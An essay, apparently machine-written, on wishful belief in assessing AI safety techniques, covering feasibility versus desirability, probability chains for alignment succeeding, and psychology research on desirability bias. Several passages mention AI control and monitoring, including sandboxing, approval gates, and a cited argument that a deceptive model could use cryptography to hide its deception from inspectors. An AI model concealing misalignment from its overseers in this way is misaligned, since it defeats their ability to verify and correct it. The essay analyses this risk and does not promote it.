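# Wishful belief about AI safety techniques, and the difference between what is feasible and what is desirable

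## Whether a safety technique is wanted, possible or likely to work

Wishful belief is having more confidence in a claim than the evidence supports because one wants it to be true. People who judge AI safety techniques, the methods meant to keep an AI system from doing serious harm, are especially at risk of it because most of them want the techniques to work. The problem is much older than AI. "The Ethics of Belief", an 1877 essay by W. K. Clifford, gives the well-known example of a shipowner who suppresses his doubts about an old ship and convinces himself that it is safe to sail.

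In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship was old and not especially well built, and she had often needed repairs. The owner had heard doubts about whether she was seaworthy. They made him unhappy, and he considered paying for a thorough but expensive overhaul. He talked himself out of it by reasoning that she had survived many voyages and storms and would survive this one, that Providence would protect families seeking better lives, and that it was ungenerous to suspect builders and contractors. By the time she sailed, he sincerely believed she was safe. She sank in mid-ocean, and he collected the insurance.

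The past voyages are real evidence that the ship is seaworthy, but weaker than the owner made them, because each one also aged the ship. His trust in Providence and his charity towards the contractors have no bearing on the state of the timbers. Clifford grants that the man was sincere but holds that his sincerity "can in no wise help him", because he reached his conviction by stifling doubts he should have investigated. Clifford then changes the story so that the ship arrives safely, on this voyage and many later ones. He holds that the owner is still guilty, though not found out, because his guilt depends on how he came by the belief. Spencer Case's introduction, also called *The Ethics of Belief*, adds that if the owner had believed on good evidence, the sinking would have been a misfortune and nobody would blame him.

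Clifford drew a general rule about evidence from the story. William James later disputed the rule, but the story's lesson does not depend on it. The lesson does require an answer to the objection that the shipowner may have been wrong only in how he acted, since a man can be certain of his ship and still have her examined before he trusts lives to her. Clifford agrees that the man has a duty to examine the ship however certain he is. But he denies that this is enough, because someone who holds a strong belief, or even wishes to hold it, cannot investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt.

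### Safety techniques and safety assessments

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers then train the model to give answers more like the highly rated ones. A developer might use this method to teach a chatbot to refuse requests for help building a weapon.

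Control means limiting and watching an AI system so that it does little harm even if it is not aligned. For example, a company might use an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to write its software. The company can run the agent on a machine with no internet connection, which engineers call sandboxing, so that the agent cannot send files anywhere even if it tries.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) uses "alignment" for the activity of creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a property of the finished system, its propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions.

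A safety assessment is a judgement of how much risk a system poses with its safety techniques in place. According to Casper and Mindermann, the main purpose of risk assessment is to understand how severe and how likely a harm would be, so that developers and regulators can tell whether a risk has crossed a threshold that requires action. Whether a company may release a system that cost billions of dollars can depend on the result. The developer is then in much the same position as the shipowner, because an unwelcome finding means expense and delay, and the developer often writes the safety argument. Bengio and colleagues also consider it unclear whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems, which makes it easier for a developer to read the evidence favourably.

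### Three questions about one technique

Anyone judging a technique has to answer three questions. Is it desirable, meaning good if it came about, whatever its chances? Is it feasible, meaning that stated people, with stated effort, could bring it about by a stated time? And is it likely to work, given what people will in fact do, which may be less than they could? (Philosophers disagree about how to analyse the "could" in the question of feasibility.)

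Suppose a person must approve every action of an AI agent before it takes effect. The agent looks after a company's servers, and two engineers do the approving.

- The agent proposes a thousand changes a minute. The rule would be good to have, but two engineers cannot carry it out. It is desirable and infeasible.
- The agent proposes a dozen changes a day. The engineers could easily read them all. But nearly every request is harmless, reading them is dull, and within a month both engineers approve without looking. The rule is desirable and feasible, and unlikely to work.
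- The agent's job is to block cyberattacks, and the engineers read every request with care. The rule will probably stop the agent from doing damage, but attackers get in while the agent waits for permission. The rule is feasible and likely to work, and on balance undesirable.

Only one mismatch cannot occur. A technique cannot be likely to work and also infeasible, since whatever people will do, they can do.

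The same questions apply to policies. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. According to Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), the executives wanted a slowdown, but competition, the US government's reluctance and geopolitics stood in the way. A slowdown was therefore desirable, at least from the executives' point of view, but the obstacles affect whether it is possible and whether it is likely to work.

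### The fallacy and why it is invalid

Whether a technique is likely to work is a question about probability, meaning a degree of confidence from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). A single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. If a forecaster gives a technique a 70% chance of working, its failure doesn't mean she made a mistake. But anyone can check her accuracy over many forecasts. She is calibrated if about 70% of the things she gives a 70% chance come true, and likewise at other levels. If only half of her 70% forecasts come true, she is overconfident at that level.

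The fallacy runs as follows, where T is any safety technique:

> Premise: It would be very good, or is necessary, for T to work.
>
> Conclusion: T can or will work.

The argument that a safety technique must be available because it is needed is invalid, since its premise can be true while its conclusion is false. In 1900, children with type 1 diabetes needed insulin as badly as such children do today, but no doctor had any to give.

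The word "necessary" makes the slip easier, because "T must work" can mean either that we need T to work or that T is certain to work. Calling T necessary for a good outcome means that if the outcome is good, then T worked. To conclude that T will work, we would also have to assume that the outcome will be good, which nobody yet knows. Without that assumption, T being necessary still implies that if T fails, the outcome will not be good.

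The same point holds for arguments that claim only to raise a probability. By Bayes' rule, learning a fact N changes the odds that T works like this:

> odds after = odds before × P(N if T works) ÷ P(N if T fails)

Suppose we badly need a safety technique. If we would need it just as badly whether it was going to work or fail, the need is equally probable in both cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the need doesn't change the odds that the technique will work.

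Hardly anyone argues this way openly. Fallacy Files' *Wishful Thinking* points out that the bare argument would look absurd even to the person tempted by it, and that the wish usually affects how they weigh evidence, making favourable evidence seem stronger than it is and unfavourable evidence weaker. The shipowner reasoned about voyages and contractors, and never argued that the ship was sound because he wanted her to be. A researcher who accepts a favourable test result at once but spends a week looking for the flaw in an unfavourable one may make the same mistake without ever stating a false premise.

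### When wanting something does raise its chances

The ratio above equals 1 only if the need has no effect on what happens. Sometimes it does have an effect, because people work on what they want and their work makes success more likely. Palomar College's *Appeal to Hope (Wishful Thinking)*, a page for logic students, accepts reasoning from desire to likelihood if the causal connections are genuine. *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009), a review of the psychological research, sets aside outcomes that people can influence. Someone with partial control over a result can reasonably expect to take steps towards it, so some of their optimism may be a forecast of their own effort.

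With invented numbers, suppose a serious research effort would give T a 30% chance of working, against 10% without one. Suppose also that the effort has a 30% chance of happening if few people care about T, and an 80% chance if many do. Then

> few care: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.16
>
> many care: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26

Wider concern has raised the chance of success by 10 percentage points, because the desire raises the chance of effort by 50 points and the effort raises the chance of success by 20 points (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). If either effect is zero, the gain is also zero, however strong the desire.

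Whether people's desire for a safety technique will lead them to work on it and whether that work will succeed are separate questions that need separate evidence. Budgets, staff and commitments from people in a position to act are evidence that the work will happen. General agreement that somebody ought to act is weak evidence, since everyone may leave the work to someone else. Expecting success requires a reason to think that this kind of work makes progress on this kind of problem, and does so before the deadline. Partial results that improve as people put in more work would be such a reason, but the urgency of the problem would not.

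The evidence that the proposed slowdown is feasible is stronger for some parts of the plan than for others. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, granted that his plan would be hard to carry out but said that "we owe it to humanity to try". He argued for making the effort without predicting that it would succeed. Anthropic and OpenAI had both committed to giving outside evaluators lasting access to their safety practices, similar to what employees have, which is some evidence of effort. But the plan also required cooperation between governments, including China's. The companies' willingness to act is much weaker evidence for that part, because it depends on the efforts of others.

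The shipowner could have acted on his wish for a safe crossing by paying for the overhaul, which would have made the crossing safer. Instead he convinced himself that the ship was already safe, and then he no longer saw any reason to pay for the repairs.

### The same errors in reverse

Dislike can distort a judgement just as desire can. "I do not want T, therefore T is impossible" has the same form as the original fallacy, and Texas State University's *Ought Is* also counts it as wishful thinking. Motivated pessimism is an estimate of success that a motive has pushed below what the evidence warrants. The motive may be dislike, but Krizan and Windschitl point out that people also sometimes lower their expectations to avoid disappointment.

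Proposals to pause AI development invite this error, because many of the people who judge whether a pause could happen would be sorry to see one. The forum post *AI pause will likely backfire* lists harms that a pause might do. It might make it more likely that a handful of AI systems suddenly become far more capable than the rest, and it might push research underground or into countries with looser rules. These are mainly reasons not to want a pause. A reader who comes away thinking "so it will never happen" has answered a different question. (Research that goes underground does count on both sides, since it also makes the pause less complete.)

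People can also call a proposal impossible without disliking it. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* grants that the idea of a global pause feels natural but doubts that one is possible. Some supporters of a pause also acknowledge the difficulty. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, wants a pause as soon as possible, expects both the international coordination and the implementation to be hard, and argues that waiting until AI reaches human level would be harder still. Readers can judge such claims by the obstacles cited. One expert, cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), thought that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Whatever that expert hoped for, others can check the comparison by asking, for instance, how many parties would have to agree and what each could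 verify about the rest.

People can also wrongly conclude that a technique is undesirable because it is infeasible. Aesop's fox could not reach the grapes and decided that they were sour. Similarly, a researcher might conclude that nobody can fully explain the inner workings of a large model, and then say that a full explanation would be of little use anyway. If a technique can't be developed soon, that may be a sound reason to spend the money elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the technique would not be worth having. People who make this mistake also stop checking whether the technique is still infeasible, because they no longer want it.

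### Hope, overconfidence and deceit

Hope requires much less than wishful belief. On the standard account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), to hope for something is to desire it and believe it possible, though many philosophers think hope involves something more. A person can hope for a cure that she thinks very unlikely. A researcher can likewise spend five years on a technique that she gives a 10% chance of working, and hope that it works. If the evidence supports 10%, her belief is not wishful. She can also plan her experiments on the assumption that it will work, as long as she keeps her estimate at 10%. Even Clifford thought people often have a duty to act on probabilities that do not yet justify belief, because that is how they get evidence that might justify it.

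General overconfidence is hard to tell apart from wishful belief, since both produce estimates that are too high. People underestimate how long their tax returns will take and overestimate how many quiz questions they have answered correctly, but Krizan and Windschitl warn that such errors can have causes unrelated to desire, such as poor information. An engineer who is equally overconfident about good and bad news is not showing wishful belief. It is also not enough to find that the people who most want a technique to work rate its chances highest. They may have joined the project because they already thought it promising, and only then come to want it to succeed. To isolate the effect of desire, psychologists run experiments that change how much people want an outcome while keeping the evidence the same.

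Deceit differs from wishful belief in that a deceiver gets others to accept what he himself thinks is false. If a company's engineers privately doubt a safeguard and its managers, knowing this, tell the public that it is reliable, the managers are misleading people, and better forecasting habits will not fix that. The shipowner did not deceive others in this way, because he believed what he would have told the passengers. But he may have deceived himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes a view on which self-deceivers recognise the evidence against their belief and wishful thinkers do not. By that standard he was a self-deceiver, since he had felt doubts and suppressed them. Wishful belief includes both cases, and an outsider who has only a confident safety assessment to go on often can't tell whether a self-deceiver or a wishful thinker wrote it.

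## What it means to call alignment feasible

Someone who calls alignment feasible may mean only that nothing rules it out, or may mean that a serious attempt would probably succeed. Political philosophers have worked out this difference in the most detail, because people often dismiss proposals such as open borders or nuclear disarmament as infeasible. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012) start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. They propose one test for whether a proposal is feasible and another for how feasible it is compared with others.

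### Possible, or probable if someone tries

Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, gives a formula for each test. On the yes-or-no test, an outcome O is feasible if some person or organisation has an action A available that gives O any chance at all:

> O is feasible if P(O given A) > 0 for at least one available action A

Only what she calls hard constraints can make an outcome fail this test. Logic and the laws of nature are permanent hard constraints. Other hard constraints are temporary or apply only to some people. For example, a builder cannot spend more money than they can raise, and a person who speaks only English cannot give a speech in Portuguese tonight.

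Lawford-Smith keeps this test weak on purpose, since nobody should rule out a very good outcome without being fairly sure that it is unattainable. But nearly everything passes a weak test. Winning ten lotteries in one day is possible, to take an example from Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, and nobody would call it feasible. For practical decisions Lawford-Smith therefore prefers to measure feasibility by degrees:

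> degree of feasibility of O = P(O given the best available action)

Soft constraints lower this number. They make success less likely without excluding it, and the most obvious ones are economic, institutional and cultural.

Calling alignment feasible can mean that the probability of achieving it is above zero or that the probability is high, and readers can mistake the first claim for the second. A researcher who argues that no law of nature forbids an aligned system has shown at most that the probability is above zero, but a reader who badly wants AI to be safe may conclude that it is high.

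The economist Tyler Cowen also treats feasibility as a matter of degree. People could give one percent more of their income to charity, and expecting ninety percent would be utopian, but no particular dollar marks the point where the request becomes infeasible. *How Do We Define the Feasible Set?* (Cowen 2004) ranks options separately by desirability and feasibility, and drops any option that another beats on both. Among the options left, a more desirable one is always less feasible, because otherwise it would have eliminated the other. So once people have discarded the inferior safety plans this way, the most desirable plan left is also the hardest to carry out, and its appeal is a sign of lower feasibility rather than higher.

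Lawford-Smith's formulas cover what would happen if the agent acted, and leave aside whether it will. An example from Estlund's *Utopophobia* (2014) shows why. The chance that he will dance like a chicken during a lecture is close to zero, yet he could easily do it, and the dance "does not get more difficult as it gets less likely". So even if people will never do something, it doesn't follow that they can't. Inability sometimes explains why an action is unlikely, but that requires separate evidence. A critic who predicts that AI companies will never agree to a pause may be right, but would still have to show that they are unable to agree. Estlund is defending demanding theories of justice, and he accepts that the likelihood of success matters when someone chooses a practical goal.

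Some agents cannot bring themselves to try. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish, and that someone is drowning in water with harmless jellyfish. Phelps would save the person if he tried, so the rescue is feasible on the "probable if he tries" account. Many people find that verdict wrong because there is no prospect of his trying, though some philosophers accept it. *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey, 2025) describes Zofia Stemplowska's answer, which is to ask whether any conceivable incentive would get the agent to try, and whether the agent would then be likely to succeed. By this test, a company that would delay a model's release for a large enough payment can delay it, even if its executives say they have no choice.

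Other philosophers count a proposal as infeasible if it would require too much sacrifice. Southwood objects that how much sacrifice a proposal would require is a different question from whether anyone can carry it out. The objection matters for AI safety because having to make a large sacrifice is a reason not to want a proposal. If the sacrifice also helps determine whether the proposal is feasible, then people's dislike of it can count, by definition, as evidence that it can't be done.

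The current dispute is about whether any single account of feasibility can be right. Southwood, in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, argues that people call an action feasible to mark it as worth deliberating about. If nobody can eliminate poverty altogether, there is no point in deciding when to do it. Carey replies that people also use the word to allocate blame, to make predictions and to compare a proposal with something that has succeeded elsewhere. Unwillingness is usually no excuse, so blame depends on what would have happened if the agent had tried, but for prediction unwillingness is an obstacle like any other. In Carey's example, campaigners against the death penalty know that voters care more about what executions cost than about human dignity. The campaigners may blame the voters for this, but it would be irresponsible to ignore it when planning. This report uses "likely"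 for Carey's predictive sense of "feasible".

### Who "we" are

The "we" in "we can align AI" might refer to one company, one government or everybody alive, and whether alignment is feasible depends on which is meant. On Lawford-Smith's account, an agent's own unwillingness does not make an action less feasible for it, but other people's unwillingness does. For example, Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans leave, but Australia would find it much harder to take them in, because he would have to let them leave first.

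Suppose a company could align its next model if it had an extra year, but its rivals refuse to slow down. Their refusal makes alignment less feasible for that company. If we ask instead what all the companies could do together, the refusal becomes the group's own unwillingness and no longer counts as an obstacle. Alignment then looks far more feasible, although nothing in the world has changed. A wishful writer can thus dismiss most of the obstacles by asking what humanity could do, and a pessimist can bring them all back by asking what a single laboratory could do.

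Lawford-Smith rejects the optimist's argument by denying that an uncoordinated crowd is an agent. A fruit-pickers' union can pick a vineyard's grapes before they rot because it can make decisions as a group, which a crowd of strangers can't do even if each of them could pick some of the grapes. For the same reason, she declines to call ending global poverty feasible, even though every country could take steps towards it. Southwood thinks this may be too strict, since the most important question in politics is often whether a divided group could become a united one. For AI, the question is whether companies and governments could unite, and evidence about what they could achieve once united does not help to answer it.

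### Five missing details

"Alignment is feasible" is incomplete in the way that "the bridge is strong enough" is incomplete until someone says what will cross it. Five details are missing: who acts, on what kind of system, by when, with how much effort, and to what reliability. Here is an invented claim that supplies them all:

> By the end of 2028, one large AI company using a fifth of its research staff can train a coding agent that works against its users' intentions in fewer than one task in a million.

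A person could accept this claim but reject it for a system far more capable than any human, or with a deadline of next March. Neither "alignment is feasible" nor "alignment is infeasible" would accurately describe that person's view.

The date matters because people can acquire abilities they lack today. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese, but she can enrol in a class and learn it. A company with no safety team can't audit its model this week, but it could hire one and audit the model next year. Lawford-Smith also asks whether an outcome would last. A method that aligns one model but fails on its successor makes alignment feasible only temporarily.

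Researchers often describe the effort required with a scale from Chris Olah of Anthropic, on which aligning very capable AI might be as hard as making steam engines safe, the Apollo programme, or P versus NP, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, uses it in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, the problem is at the steam-engine level and they can solve it. He considers the Apollo level still very possible and is somewhat sceptical of anything as hard as P versus NP. These comparisons with precedents, one of the uses that Carey describes, estimate the size of the job but not whether anyone will finish it before a deadline. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* asks separately whether the work will be done in time and answers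 "Very likely not".

### What researchers claim when they call alignment solvable

People with very different expectations about AI agree that alignment has a solution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that people could find an adequate one given sufficient time and effort. They leave aside the separate question of whether anyone will, because their subject is feasibility. Since "sufficient" can mean any amount, their claim comes close to the yes-or-no test and does not support a forecast for this decade.

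In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, but he granted in it that alignment is solvable in principle. He thinks that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares those ideas to the ReLU, a function that neural networks apply to the numbers passing through them. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It works much better than the more complicated functions that most networks used for decades before researchers found and adopted it. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is in a similar state, but that researchers can't keep experimenting as they did with those functions, because the first serious failure to align a sufficiently powerful system would kill everyone.

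The remark about the textbook is therefore a claim about missing knowledge. He sees the deadline as a major obstacle and the laws of nature as a very minor one. Quoting the remark as a sign of hope, or the rest of the list as an argument that alignment is impossible, misrepresents him.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, as writing that risk is "very elastic to how much people try", meaning that it falls a good deal when people try harder. He thinks political will for international coordination, together with large investments in safety work, could reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%. Anyone who quotes 7% as his forecast is assuming that governments and companies will make that effort. In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly thinks safe, aligned AI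 is possible, but that we won't get it without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors.

### Arguments that control is impossible

Some researchers think no amount of time or effort would be enough. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He objects that safety research assumes the problem is solvable although nobody has shown this rigorously, whereas computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in it. This is a fair warning against wishful planning, but the lack of a proof that the problem is solvable doesn't show that it is unsolvable.

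"Impossible" is ambiguous. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between a mathematical proof from stated axioms and "I can't see any way to do that". The second can be good evidence if the speaker has looked hard, but only about the approaches the speaker considered. A claim that nobody can ever align an AI covers every approach anyone will ever think of, and a single success would refute it. Yampolskiy accepts this and aims for an argument of the mathematical kind.

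His conclusion depends on the kind of system and the reliability he has in mind. He considers a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because it is the hardest case. He grants that engineers can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses, and he leaves the cases in between for later work. A method that controlled the hardest system would probably control easier ones too, but even a sound proof that people cannot control a self-improving superintelligence would not show that they cannot control the systems companies will build over the next few years.

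On reliability, Yampolskiy requires complete safety. He thinks the best we can hope for is "Safer AI", and that this is not enough when human existence is at stake. Yudkowsky's standard is far lower, since he would accept a powerful and useful system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. It may be impossible to make such a system 100% safe but possible to make it 99% safe.

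Small risks add up, which is a good reason to want more than 99%. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%. This is a reason to seek very high reliability and to reduce the risk over time, but it doesn't make perfection necessary. If the yearly risk started at 1% and halved each year, the total risk would always stay below 2%.

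Another argument starts from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever behave in some given way. In a comment on Yudkowsky's list, Hubinger inferred that nobody can in general use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to pick out models that behave as desired. He also noted that one can instead check for an internal property that guarantees the behaviour. For instance, a program with no instructions for using a network cannot send files over one, and an engineer can search for such instructions. This check will also reject some harmless programs that contain the instructions but never run them. Whether a large neural network has any internal property that is both easy to check and sufficient for safety is an open question that the theorem does not settle.

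### Working without anyone knowing that it works

In the same comment, Hubinger also argued that nobody can verify that a model is safe without access to its training process, however good the tools for looking inside it, because a deceptive model might have used cryptography to hide its deception. If he is right, a company's alignment technique could work, but an inspector who saw only the finished model could not tell whether it was aligned or deceptive.

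The claim that someone can align a system needs separate evidence from the claim that someone can verify that it is aligned. Anthropic has published a plan on its Alignment Science Blog in which developers look for signs of misalignment, return to an earlier stage of training if they find any, and try again. They stop when the system "appears, as best we can tell, to be well aligned". Developers could reach that point with an aligned model or with one whose faults their audits missed.

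Verification also affects which techniques people accept. A regulator who insists on proof will reject a technique that works if nobody can show that it works. A regulator who accepts weaker evidence will approve more of the techniques that work, along with some that do not.

### From "a solution exists" to "it will work"

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that a solvable problem is not yet a solved one. The distance between the two can be large even for someone who is almost sure that a solution exists. In this example all the numbers are invented:

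| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| A solution exists | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Researchers find it in time | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Developers adopt it | 0.6 | 0.285 |
| It works when they first rely on it | 0.7 | about 0.20 |

A person with these estimates can truthfully say that alignment is almost certainly solvable while giving this route an 80% chance of failing. Proving that a solution exists would raise the overall chance of success only from 0.20 to 0.21. More effort could raise it to about 0.42 if it increased the chance of finding the solution in time to 0.7 and the chance of adoption to 0.9. Greenblatt's claim about effort is that changes of this sort are large.

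Each probability must assume that the earlier steps succeeded. The 0.7 in the last row is the chance that a real solution works, once researchers have found it and developers have adopted it. Someone who instead estimates the chance that whatever companies end up using will work the first time might say 0.4, because that estimate includes futures in which researchers found no solution and companies used something worse. Putting 0.4 in the last row would count the earlier failures twice and lower the total to about 0.11.

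Adding steps also lowers the total probability, sometimes for no good reason. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions on which a safety plan that Google published in April 2025 depends, and warns that all eight are much less likely to hold together than any one is alone. If each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all eight hold is 0.43. The warning is sound if each condition is necessary and has a 10% chance of failing even when the others hold. But a writer who is reluctant to put any step above 0.9 can make almost any outcome, including a disaster, look improbable by dividing the path to it into enough steps.

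The most serious omission is usually other ways to reach the same result. The table describes only one. Suppose that when alignment fails, control techniques such as sandboxing still have a 25% chance of preventing serious harm. The chance of avoiding serious harm is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40, twice the original figure. The 25% must be an estimate for the cases where alignment has failed. If it fails because companies rush, rushing will probably weaken their controls too. With 10% in place of 25%, the total is 0.28.

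The total would also rise if developers could survive a failure at the last step and try again. If the second try had a 50% chance of success, the final factor would rise from 0.7 to 0.85 and the total from 0.20 to 0.24. Anthropic's plan relies on repeated attempts. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who told Transformer that he had left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, also believes that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. He expects progress to be too smooth, and new models too expensive, for any one model to gain a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but he expects some of the most dangerous problems to appear only in systems powerful enough to kill everyone. Much of their disagreement about whether alignment will succeed is about whether people would survive the failures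 they could learn the most from.

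## How wanting an outcome changes the estimate of it

Every probability in a calculation like these is an estimate, and most people who make such estimates hope the total will be high. Since the early 1950s psychologists have tested whether wanting an outcome alone raises people's forecasts of it, an effect they call desirability bias. They have found it many times, but mainly when people have to name the outcome they expect. When people give a probability instead, the effect is usually much smaller and often absent.

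When people expect the outcome they want, this doesn't show that wanting it changed their estimate. In the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Krizan and Windschitl, in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007), give two other possible explanations for such figures. Some voters may back a candidate because they think he will win, much as researchers may join a project because they think it promising. Others may have heard good things about him that make them both like him and expect him to win. Krizan and Windschitl therefore searched for experiments that varied what people wanted and used outcomes participants could not influence. They found only 17 reports.

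### Cards, quizzes and toy cars

Most of these experiments used a design that R. Marks introduced in a 1951 study of children. The experimenter tells a child how many cards in a pack are picture cards and whether drawing one will win or lose a point, then asks whether the child expects to draw one. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point. The difference is smaller in adults. In a 1953 repeat with students, 61% expected the card when it would win points and 48% when it would lose them.

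Krizan and Windschitl pooled twelve samples from games of chance, with 841 people, and found that making an outcome desirable multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.26. If half of a group would predict a card when it loses them money, about 69% would predict it when it wins them money. Urging or paying people to be accurate made little difference to this effect, though few studies had tested that.

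When experimenters asked for a probability or a level of confidence, the average effect was almost zero, at 0.01 standard deviations, and half the results leaned towards pessimism. This may be partly because the question was too easy, since anyone who knows that five cards in ten are marked can answer "50%" without thinking about what they want. But the effect was still small, at 0.20 standard deviations, in five experiments on less predictable contests such as darts and quizzes. Krizan and Windschitl called the evidence for desirability bias "surprisingly thin".

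Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, noticed that the experimenter in the older card studies knew which card would pay and could have hinted at the answer by tone of voice. They had a computer show each card's value and record the prediction, so that the experimenter saw neither. Fifteen students made predictions for 30 decks, with a dollar to win or lose on some of the draws and 25 cents for every correct prediction, and they still showed the desirability bias.

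Their explanation is that people often judge the evidence correctly but guess in the direction they would like. Someone who knows that 40% of the cards are winners can still predict a winner, because winners do come up and any prediction about a shuffled deck feels arbitrary. In another experiment from the same series, participants answered questions such as whether a whale or a lion makes the louder noise, and stood to earn money if a particular answer was true. Windschitl, Miller and colleagues report in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the money had no significant effect overall and changed answers only on questions that the experimenters had made almost impossibly hard.

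Windschitl and colleagues found that students' wishes affected their predictions most when the evidence favoured neither side. They used toy car races because most forecasts involve both chance and missing knowledge, whereas a shuffled deck involves only chance and a quiz question only missing knowledge. They randomly assigned 53 students to a blue or a yellow team, gave them points towards a snack whenever their team's car won, and let them handle each pair of cars before predicting the winner. When the two cars looked equally fast, the yellow team picked the yellow car in 75% of its predictions, and the blue team picked it in 43%. When the yellow car looked clearly faster, the figures were 85% and 83%, which is no significant difference.

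The experimenters had also expected more wishful predictions on a bumpy track, where luck played a larger part, but they found about as much bias on a smooth one. A sign over the track reading "Opportunity Parkway" or "Hazard Parkway" made no difference either. The bias appeared again in a computer game with 256 online participants, so it is not limited to card experiments.

### "Will it win?" and "Is it more likely to win?"

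Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, showed 269 students the end of a close basketball game. A coin flip had assigned each student a team, and the student would get a candy bar if that team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but was one point behind. The experimenters then asked some students which team would win and others which team was more likely to win. The two questions should get the same answer, but 75% of the first group chose their own team, compared with 49% of the second.

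Almost all of this difference came from students on the losing side. Among those with the white team, 74% predicted that white would win, but only 31% judged white more likely to win. An experiment with footage of an endurance race showed the same pattern. Park and colleagues think people hear "which will win?" as a request for a hunch and "which is more likely?" as a request to assess the evidence. When 101 other people rated the two questions on a scale from assessment to hunch, they placed "which will win?" modestly closer to the hunch end.

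Experts can also make predictions that conflict with the probabilities they give. Park and colleagues cite a study of oil exploration experts, many of whom predicted that a well would succeed after giving it less than a 30% chance. The researchers didn't vary what the experts wanted, so desire may not be the cause. A manager who asks "Will this monitor catch a model that tries to sabotage our code?" may likewise hear "yes" from an engineer who would have said 30% if asked for a number. The manager will then be overconfident, even if the engineer's own estimate is sensible.

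### Caring more, and learning from results

Students have little reason to care whether they win a candy bar, so Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, studied American football fans, who care a great deal and find out every week whether they were right. The 386 fans in the analysis predicted the winners of games throughout the 17-week 2008 season and were paid for accuracy. Their favourite teams won exactly half of their games on average, but the fans predicted a win for their favourite at least 60% of the time in every week of the season.

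The fans got better at telling which games their team would win and which it would lose, but they were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks. Experience can help forecasters tell good prospects from bad and still leave all their estimates too high.

The bias was largest in games that bookmakers considered even, where fans predicted a win for their team about 70% of the time. When their team had only a 30% chance, fans still predicted a win about half the time, although a fan who always named the likelier winner would never have picked it. Massey and colleagues describe this as turning a 30% chance into a 50% chance, and a 50% chance into a 70% chance. That goes beyond their data, because the fans named winners and did not give probabilities. Given the results of the basketball experiment, the same fans might well have given much more realistic probabilities.

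The fans were not randomly assigned to their teams, so the link between preference and prediction might have another cause. Massey and colleagues therefore controlled for each team's strength, the fan's familiarity with it and the bookmakers' forecast. They also found that the more a fan wanted to win a particular game, the more likely they were to predict a win. Massey and colleagues think it unlikely that fans predicted wins out of loyalty without believing them, since that loyalty would have to vary from week to week and give way in games with an obvious winner. They acknowledge that they can't be certain what the fans believed.

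### Fear of a bad outcome

People usually want a safety technique to work because they are afraid of what will happen if it doesn't. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments closest to this situation, five with a total of 1,714 people. Participants saw a pattern briefly and had to identify it. According to Neuroscience News, the patterns included stripes at different angles and coloured dots, and some signalled a mild electric shock, for people in the laboratory, or a loss of money, for people online. Participants identified the threatening patterns correctly less often than the harmless ones, and the effect was stronger when the pattern was more ambiguous.

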